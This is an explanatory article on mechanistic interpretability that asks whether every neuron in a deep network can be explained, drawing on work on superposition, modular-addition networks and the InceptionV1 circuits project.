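# Can Every Neuron in a Deep Network Be Explained?

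## What a neuron is and what it would take to explain every one

A neural network computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. No programmer chooses these numbers. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's predictions are good, and this does not require anyone to know how the network arrives at those predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the quantities that a trained network computes between input and output, and try to explain what each part does.

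The neuron was one of the first parts of a network that researchers tried to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in the 2010s inspected image networks and found edge detectors. Others went through text networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. People picked these examples because they were clear. They show that some neurons have an explanation, but they are weak evidence about the neurons that nobody wrote up. Whether those have explanations too depends partly on what counts as a neuron and what counts as an explanation.

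### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number, its activation. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") process each token's vector separately, through a wide row of neurons, and these are the neurons meant here. In an ordinary MLP layer, each one computes

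a = σ(w_in · x + b)

where x is the vector that the layer reads, w_in is the neuron's list of input weights and b is a constant, the bias. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The activation function σ then bends the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a · w_out to the residual stream. Its output vector w_out is fixed after training, so the neuron always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies.

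Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a neuron small enough to check by hand. The input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the weights are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) and there is no bias. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the output vector is (1, 0, −2), the neuron adds about (0.67, 0, −1.33) to the stream. A second neuron with weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92) gets −3.02 from the same input. ReLU turns that into zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

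Apart from a constant, the layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Anyone who knew when each neuron fires, how strongly, and what its output vector does would therefore understand the whole layer, so it seems reasonable to hope that a layer can be explained neuron by neuron.

Many newer models, the Llama family among them, use a gated neuron of a type known as SwiGLU. It has two lists of input weights:

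a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It behaves like a smooth ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU neuron is either off or positive. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it can reach either sign in two ways. With a gate input of 2 or −2 and an up input of 3 or −3, the results are:

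| Gate input | Up input | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts it strongly |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts it weakly |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | adds it weakly |

A neuron's weaker activations can still matter. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and kept the strongest examples for every neuron under each sign combination. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that makes "again" more likely as the next word, while both its input lists point away from "again". The two lists are similar, which suggests that the gate and up inputs should mostly share a sign and make the activation positive. But 67.7% of the time the gate was positive and the up input negative, so the neuron was making "again" less likely. The strongest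 examples fit the output vector only when both inputs were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. Those examples were on words like "once", where "again" could well come next. Their activations never exceeded 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 elsewhere, so a search for the neuron's strongest activations would have missed the only behaviour that was easy to interpret. For reasons like this, some researchers treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, its two poles.

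In a convolutional image network, a filter slides over the picture and produces a map of responses, one number per position. Feucht and Bau count the whole filter as one neuron, but note that other researchers call the map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in it. Here a channel counts as one neuron, because the filter applies the same weights at every position.

### What fires it, what it adds, and what depends on it

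Explaining a neuron can mean answering quite different questions, such as what makes it fire, what its activation adds to later computation, and how much worse the network would do without it.

To find what triggers a neuron, researchers usually run the network over a large collection of inputs, pull out those with the highest activations and look for what they share. This is easy to do and the results are often persuasive, sometimes more than they should be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction in activation space very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. It also notes that arbitrary directions tend to yield plausible interpretations. A description based on top examples is therefore a hypothesis, and it covers only the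 upper end of the neuron's activation range.

A neuron affects the rest of the model through its output vector. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with a vector for that token, so comparing a neuron's output vector with those token vectors shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. This comparison leaves out how the neuron changes the inputs of later layers, which may be most of its effect if it is in an early layer.

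Researchers measure how much a network depends on a neuron by ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and measuring what changes. The average is often the fairer choice. If a neuron's activation is near 5 on every input, later layers have adjusted to that constant, and zeroing the neuron removes both the constant and the information. In an example from Feucht and Bau, researchers matched one unit in a scene-classification network to snow by comparing the image regions where the unit was most active with the regions that a separate model labelled as snow. Zeroing that single unit cut accuracy on "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

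Ablation puts the network into states that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the component. It can also understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing one. But unlike the other two methods, ablation tests how much the network depends on a neuron, which can differ from how easy the neuron is to describe. Removing a neuron with a clear trigger and an obvious output vector may make almost no difference, while removing one that nobody can describe may disrupt much of what its layer does.

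### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are hard to describe in one line because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation alters the network's behaviour in connection with both.

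Superposition is a hypothesis to explain the polysemanticity that researchers observe. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

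Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce exactly this. Their toy network receives a list of features, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When a network has only two dimensions to represent five features that are always active, it represents the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

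In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, and directions two corners apart are at 144°, with a cosine of about −0.81. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only one feature is on, at full strength. When the network reads the features back, that feature reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 although they are absent, and the other two read −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative bias reduces the 0.31 readings, and the network lengthens its vectors slightly to make up for what the bias subtracts from the true reading. On inputs like this one, the pentagon therefore fits five features into two dimensions with little error.

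The scheme can fail badly when two features are active at once. If they are neighbours, both outputs are too high, at 1.31 before the bias. If they are two corners apart, each output is only 0.19, while the output for the absent feature between them is 0.62, the highest of all. But with five independent features, each active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2.3% of inputs. The scheme works because such overlaps are rare and because the network has a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear version never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe the trade-off as dividing a limited capacity among features. Each feature gets between zero and one dimension's worth, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so each of the pentagon's five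 features gets two fifths of a dimension.

With one corner of the pentagon on the horizontal axis, that axis responds to all five features and the vertical one to four. These axes are not strictly neurons, because nothing in the toy network distinguishes them from other directions, and rotating the whole pentagon would not change its output. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are also arbitrary in this way. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which tends to encourage features to line up with neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network with ten features and five neurons, many neurons each represented a single feature. As they made the features rarer, more neurons represented several, and both kinds could appear in the same network.

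Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they aren't enough to infer it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the two feature directions by 45°, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features completely. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. The paper cites work on small networks with at least as many neurons as features, where random starting weights left several features on the same neuron and pressure towards sparse activity during training kept them there.

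In other cases the calculation itself calls for mixing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural way to do that with ReLU neurons is to approximate two squares and subtract:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A neuron that helps build the first square fires when x is large and also when y is large. It looks polysemantic to someone who varies one input at a time, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The same post suggests other possible causes of polysemanticity. Features may share a neuron because they usually occur together, and the network may not represent some features as directions at all. The post's author still expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real networks. That seems a fair reading of the evidence,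 though Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

The cause matters for explaining every neuron. If the features are merely rotated, a change of axes yields a clean description with no more units than the layer has neurons. If they are in superposition, no such change of axes exists, so many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a much larger set of directions to describe the same activations. A neuron-by-neuron account can still work in some cases of superposition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) imagine a layer of 100 neurons in which each represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. If no two neurons share a feature, 100 two-part descriptions would cover all 200 features. The harder case is a feature spread over many neurons, each of which also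 carries pieces of many other features. A list of what activates each neuron can then be accurate and still leave out the feature.

### Four ways to measure coverage

Claims to have explained most of a network rest on different counts.

The simplest measure of how fully a network's neurons have been explained is the share with an adequate description. This share depends heavily on what researchers accept as adequate, and it counts every neuron equally, including those that hardly ever fire.

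A stricter test asks how well the descriptions predict activations. Someone who has only the description, either a person or another language model, guesses how active the neuron will be on new inputs, and the researchers compare the guesses with the real values. One common score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the guesses) / (variance of the real activations)

A perfect set of guesses scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The score exposes vague descriptions. For example, "fires on punctuation" may fit all the top examples but still score poorly if the neuron doesn't fire on most punctuation. However, the score doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the neuron.

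Performance kept under replacement does bear on use. Researchers take out the real component, put in what the explanation predicts, and see how far the network's loss rises, loss being the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Complete removal of the component sets the zero point:

share kept = (loss with the component removed − loss with the explanation in its place) / (loss with the component removed − original loss)

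Researchers can also express the damage as lost computing power. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a learned dictionary of 16 million features, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute. Replacement tests whether an explanation can substitute for the part of the network it describes, but it does not show whether the network computes things in the same way. Shi and colleagues therefore treat these as separate claims.

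The last count covers predictions instead of neurons. It is the share of the network's predictions for which the explanation reproduces the answer or identifies the components responsible for it. This is closest to what a user of the network would want to know, but it depends on the choice of inputs. An explanation that handles common phrases may cover most predictions in ordinary text but few of the difficult ones.

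These figures can differ widely for the same layer. Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0, and fixing all 100 neurons in one layer at their average activations raises the loss to 4.0. The layer then contributes 1.0. Suppose also that researchers have described 90 of the neurons, and that the descriptions predict their activations perfectly. Those 90 neurons contribute only 0.5 in total, about 0.006 each, while the ten undescribed neurons contribute the other 0.5, or 0.05 each. (In a real network the contributions would not add up so neatly.) Replacing the 90 with their predicted activations and holding the ten at their averages raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, so describing 90% of the neurons accounts for only half of the layer's contribution.

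The researchers have explained 90% of the layer by neuron count and (4.0 − 3.5) / (4.0 − 3.0), or 50%, by performance kept. If the ten neurons matter on only one token in five, the explanation gets the network's output right on the other 80% of tokens, so a report could also quote 80%. Realistic descriptions would predict activations imperfectly, which would lower the 50% but not the 90%. A second team that described only the ten heavy neurons would have explained 10% of the layer by neuron count and the same 50% by performance kept.

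## Modular addition: a small network in which nearly every neuron is accounted for

One of the most complete accounts of a trained transformer is of a network that only does addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons on this task, then worked out from its weights and activations how it gets the answer.

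There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network was trained on 30% of them. It quickly memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly began to get the others right too, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that a general method had been forming well before this jump. Weight decay, which pushes weights to be small during training, then removed most of what the network had memorised. The explanation describes the network after this removal.

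### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a / 113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Counting from 0 to 113 makes k full turns and returns to the start, so 17 and 130 share a position, as the task requires. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, A and B. It only has their cosines and sines, but two school identities are enough:

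cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The attention heads and the neurons between them produce these products. The output weights then give every candidate answer, at angle C, a score of

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when C equals A + B. Computing the score takes only a weighted sum, because cos C and sin C are constants stored in the output weights.

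Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14, where each unit is worth about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and their sines 0.94 and −0.53, so

cos(A + B) = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79

sin(A + B) = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 sits. But 25 is only 3.2° away at this frequency and scores 0.998, so frequency 14 can barely tell the two apart. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. With equal weights (the real ones differ somewhat), three of the candidates compare as follows:

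| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

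### How many of the 512 neurons fit

Nanda and colleagues fitted a formula to each neuron's activation, using the sines and cosines of A and B and their pairwise products, all at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the formula explained more than 85% of the variance. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and the output weights of each group contain only that group's frequency.

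The researchers then replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values from their formulas. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. The test did not cover the other 79 neurons, which they left as they were.

A second test covered the whole layer, whose activity affects the output almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss. Removing it instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. The 79 neurons' activity outside the ten directions therefore doesn't help the network. These neurons may well contribute along the ten directions too, but no formula describes how.

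The simplified network does the task better than the original because the part the researchers removed was mostly interference. But it is a different network, and the explanation describes the original's method without the small errors the original makes in carrying it out.

### What the formulas left unexplained

A ReLU neuron only replaces negative sums with zero, so it cannot multiply two cosines. A fitted formula describes the resulting activation fairly well, but it does not show how hundreds of these cut-off sums combine into a clean product. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argued that this gap left the MLP layer a black box, since earlier work had described its inputs and outputs and had checked the link between them by running the network on the inputs.

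They studied a network similar to the first, with modulus 59 and 512 neurons. Its attention is fixed, so it averages the two numbers' positions on each circle. The average of two points at angles A and B lies along the line at angle (A + B)/2, so the neurons have to double that angle to get A + B.

Most neurons in this network again have one dominant frequency. Within a frequency group, each neuron has a preferred direction φ. Its activation follows ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 − φ)), scaled by the length of the average, and its output weights favour answers at angle 2φ. The doubling is almost exact, and the preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

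An example with five neurons shows why this works. Suppose their preferred directions are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and (A + B)/2 is 30°, so the right answer is at 60°. The first neuron has an activation of cos 30° = 0.87 and the second cos 42° = 0.74, while ReLU sets the other three to zero. The first neuron favours answers at 0° and the second favours answers at 144°. Both are far from 60°, but adding an arrow of length 0.87 pointing to 0° and one of length 0.74 pointing to 144° gives an arrow pointing to 59°.

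With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over the full circle:

∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 − φ)) · cos(C − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C)

The right-hand side is the score the network has to compute. The ReLU makes this possible because it cuts off the negative half of a cosine wave, which creates, among other things, a wave of twice the frequency. The output weights extract that wave, and the other terms cancel when summed around the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, as in numerical integration. When Yip and colleagues compared the network's sum with the exact integral, the error was 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency.

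A neuron-by-neuron description would miss this. "Active when the half-angle is near 72°" correctly describes when the second neuron activates, and the neuron's output weights suggest that it signals answers near 144°. But it actually contributes one term to a sum, and the other terms correct it. Yip et al. conclude more broadly in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a shorter workshop version, that neurons need not be switches that test for features, since several together can compute a continuous quantity.

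The network also uses activity that the single-frequency formula leaves out, even though the formula can explain over 90% of a neuron's variance. If A and B are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to zero and the neurons receive almost no signal. The network's scores should then shrink, but a formula without this shrinking fits them better, explaining 98% of their variance rather than 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak second frequency in the neurons, almost always twice the main one, which helps the right answer most when the average is near zero.

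This account describes most such networks well, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks of this kind. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, setting aside neurons dominated by a constant. In those 100 networks, 82% of the frequency groups approximated the integral with errors below 10% on every measure.

### Proof length as a test of an explanation

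*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a demanding test of an explanation, which is to turn it into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy and measure how much computation the proof takes. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a similar guarantee with much less computation. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open, so a vague explanation yields a weak guarantee.

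Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. These have attention but no MLP neurons. They attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Averaged over 151 networks, three of the proofs came out like this:

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
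| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs requires the most understanding of the network, and its guarantee is weaker because that understanding is only approximate. In networks where a central simplification was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation, measuring accuracy by the strength of the guarantee and simplicity by the shortness of the proof.

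Yip and colleagues applied the test to neurons. Running their layer on all 3,481 inputs takes about 228 million multiplications for one of its weight matrices alone. With the integral account, one short calculation bounds the error for every input at once, because the error depends mainly on how evenly the neurons' preferred directions cover the circle. The guaranteed error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size. Anything below 100% beats having no explanation, so the explanation passes the test, but not by much. The bound is more than ten times the error they measured (3 to 5%), because errors in neighbouring stretches of the circle partly cancel and the proof has no quick way to account for this. It also covers only the main part of the layer's computation, and Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the final scores to future work.

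### Corrections and extensions since 2025

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the method in the original network ("clock") and the one with fixed attention ("pizza") are both versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Researchers had treated the two as different algorithms. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. With several frequencies, only one number is in all the sets, as in the table for 50 + 80.

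McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with formulas in deeper networks. In plain MLPs of up to four layers, they could fit every neuron with sine waves, and the networks kept 100% accuracy. In transformers, simple waves worked for the first layer, but neurons in later layers needed sums of several kinds of term. They still do not know how many neurons each frequency requires, and they consider an answer necessary for fully understanding the task.

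Their results also explain why some networks use more frequencies than others. With learned embeddings or extra layers, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network of this second kind, with modulus 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. No other study of this task has come closer to accounting for every neuron. They say earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. Their explanation is that evenly spread phases cancel the errors of individual neurons. This overlaps a good deal with the integral account, but they support it with a proof for neurons that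 square their input.

Their account of where the formulas come from is newer. At the start of training, each neuron contains a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. A neuron's final role therefore depends largely on its random starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) had also derived, for a similar network, that neurons should group by frequency and spread out their phases.

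The same structure also appears in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. Interventions on the weights showed that the network's accuracy depended on the frequencies. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task and shows a neuron whose input matches the theoretical wave at frequency 11 almost perfectly, though one neuron is weak evidence for a whole layer.

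*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) instead measures whole layers. It averages each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then calculates what share of the total variation remains after averaging. Neurons with large activations count for more, so this share can be high even if many weak neurons do not fit.

### Why the method has not simply scaled

In all these studies, the researchers knew exactly what the network was computing. They also had a suitable mathematical tool, since breaking a function into sine waves is the natural way to analyse anything cyclic. Once the weights looked periodic, there was an obvious family of formulas to try. There is no such family for most neurons in a language model. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which reproduced the modulus-113 result, describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". The paper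 proposed a generalisation to other groups of operations, such as permutations, but McCracken and colleagues report that later work found a different mechanism in the permutation networks.

Even with those advantages, the work was slow. *An interactive introduction to grokking* calls it surprising that a construction for the simplest one-layer version took so long to find, with many people looking for it over 18 months. The trained network had no superposition to complicate matters. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and say that it needs automated tools before it can be practical.

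The clean result also depends on how the network was trained. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. Networks trained with a fifth of their neurons off at a time still got about 99.6% of answers right, but the cosine formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in their scores.

The small number of inputs also matters, because researchers could check every claim about the original network on all 12,769 questions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs. Short proofs are meant to make exhaustive checking unnecessary, but Gross and colleagues had difficulty with a single attention layer. They approximated several matrices that the network multiplies together, and each approximation introduced a small error. They had to assume that these errors combined in the worst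 way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee was useless. In a network with more layers, there are more of these errors to combine.

Parts of the account have carried over to larger models. According to *a geometric calculator*, a write-up by the interpretability company Goodfire, language models represent a number by its positions on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. Researchers knew what to look for from the modular-addition work, but numbers are a small part of what a language model's neurons process.

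## InceptionV1: from the cat-and-car neuron to a retrained network

The best-known evidence against the idea that every neuron can be explained comes from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier that Google researchers released in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a team could study them one at a time.

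Researchers chose InceptionV1 partly because its neurons looked easy to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on tools for inspecting image networks, used it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". The network later became the standard example of unreadable neurons.

### The circuits project

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1 the way biologists study cells, by examining single neurons and the weights between them. After thousands of hours of this work, they believed the typical neuron could be understood.

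The researchers' best case was a family of curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b. Each of these neurons fires for curved edges in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When the researchers generated images to maximise each neuron's activation, a technique called feature visualisation, the images showed curves. Photographs that activated the neurons strongly also contained curves, and those that activated them moderately contained less perfect ones. The researchers also tested artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started. They could read a curve-finding procedure from the incoming weights, and they found that later neurons used the detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set new weights by hand, which largely reproduced the original behaviour.

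Some other neurons took longer to understand. One group puzzled the researchers until they saw that it responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. This helps to detect the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and decided that they did not, because feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Introductions such as AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* still use 4e:55 to explain polysemantic neurons.

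Such neurons are a problem mainly because they make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 relationships, so nobody can read it as a single statement such as "wheels are evidence of a car".

Another part of the network suggested that this mixing was useful rather than an accident of training. One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. It fed into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, where Olah and colleagues had expected another clean car detector. Since the network had a pure car neuron, it had evidently been able to separate cars from dogs before mixing them. The researchers called this superposition. They reasoned that because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers could still distinguish them, and the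 network would need fewer neurons. Elhage and colleagues later used their pentagon to show that such storage can work in principle, but the car circuit was the original example from a real network.

The last layer looked even worse. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. A report on the essay by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, gives the estimate at the time as about 5%.

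### The missing curve detectors

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder should find some that no single neuron represents. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) tested this on five early layers, using dictionaries two to eight times the size of the original layer. Gorton sampled photographs at ten levels of activation to avoid judging features only by their strongest examples.

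No neuron in the known family of curve detectors covers certain orientations. Gorton found autoencoder features that detect several of them. The autoencoder's only input is the layer's activations, so neurons that appear to do other things must jointly represent these curves. Some of the signal may also come from weak responses in neighbouring curve detectors, much as the neurons of the addition network jointly represent an angle to which none of them is tuned. A list of what each neuron detects would have omitted these orientations.

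The autoencoders also split some neurons into simpler features. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. It was split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artifact of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activity. The feature for both orientations shrank and the other two grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features researchers find depend partly on the autoencoder's settings.

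Gorton presents these results as examples and does not count how many neurons need splitting. The examples come from the early layers, where the neurons were already the easiest to interpret.

### A second look at both examples

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argues in the 2026 essay that the paper misread both of its examples. He calls the essay informal and "a working hypothesis".

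*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he now explains 4e:55 as a detector of a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), another Chinese report on the essay, adds that fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues relied on feature visualisation to rule out a common property, which 雷峰网 describes as their mistake. The method repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of animals, so adding whiskers or fur can be an easy way to raise the activation even if the neuron mainly responds to something else. Cammarata's team changed the settings so that the generated images would activate the network as real photographs do. They also studied which images suppress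 each neuron. InceptionV1's neurons have a ReLU, so later layers receive only a zero for those images, but the images still help show what the neuron's input weights measure.

Unlike the old list of three things, the V-shape explanation gives a reason to expect a response to flames. But V shapes are common in objects such as shirt collars, rooftops and open books, and a loose enough description of an outline will fit almost any pair of objects. A strong response to plain V shapes drawn without fur or chrome would be more convincing evidence, and Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors in this way. It would also help to know how often the neuron fails to respond when a V is present. The explanation also has to cover cat legs, where the V is harder to see.

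Cammarata's case against the car circuit is stronger because it tests a prediction. If the network had stored "car" across a set of dog neurons, something in a later layer should combine those neurons in the right proportions to recover "car", but he says that "nothing reads that combination". He also writes that he never saw another such circuit and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published one.

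According to 雷峰网, he thinks the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including both dogs' faces and cars seen from the front. These neurons then pass their signal to both the car circuits and the dog circuits in later layers. This fits the claim that nothing reads the combination only if the car circuits use "faces the camera" as one clue among several, not as a code for "car".

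If Cammarata is right, the car circuit, the first claimed example of superposition in a real network, does not show superposition. That would not refute Gorton's results, which come from the same network but do not depend on the car circuit. Cammarata is also sceptical of sparse autoencoders. 雷峰网 reports that he found their features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, whereas Gorton's examples are narrower than the neurons they come from. The two may have looked at different layers or used different settings, and there are too few examples on each side to show which result is typical.

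### The retrained network

Cammarata thinks almost the whole last layer had seemed unreadable because the architecture made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools made the result look even worse. Reinterpreting a few neurons would not explain why so much of the layer had seemed unreadable.

A lack of residual connections is one way an architecture could have this effect. In InceptionV1, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's, so a layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need, including information it doesn't use itself. Residual connections give an image network the equivalent of a transformer's residual stream, so information can pass a layer unchanged and the layer's neurons can be used for other computations.

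Cammarata trained a network the same size as InceptionV1 on the same data, with modern architectural improvements. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable and that the network is broadly readable throughout. DeepTech identifies it as a ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, which would make it more a different network than a repaired InceptionV1.

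He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the larger versions had more specific neurons. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If small networks saved space by superposition, their neurons should instead have combined unrelated things, such as cars and dogs.

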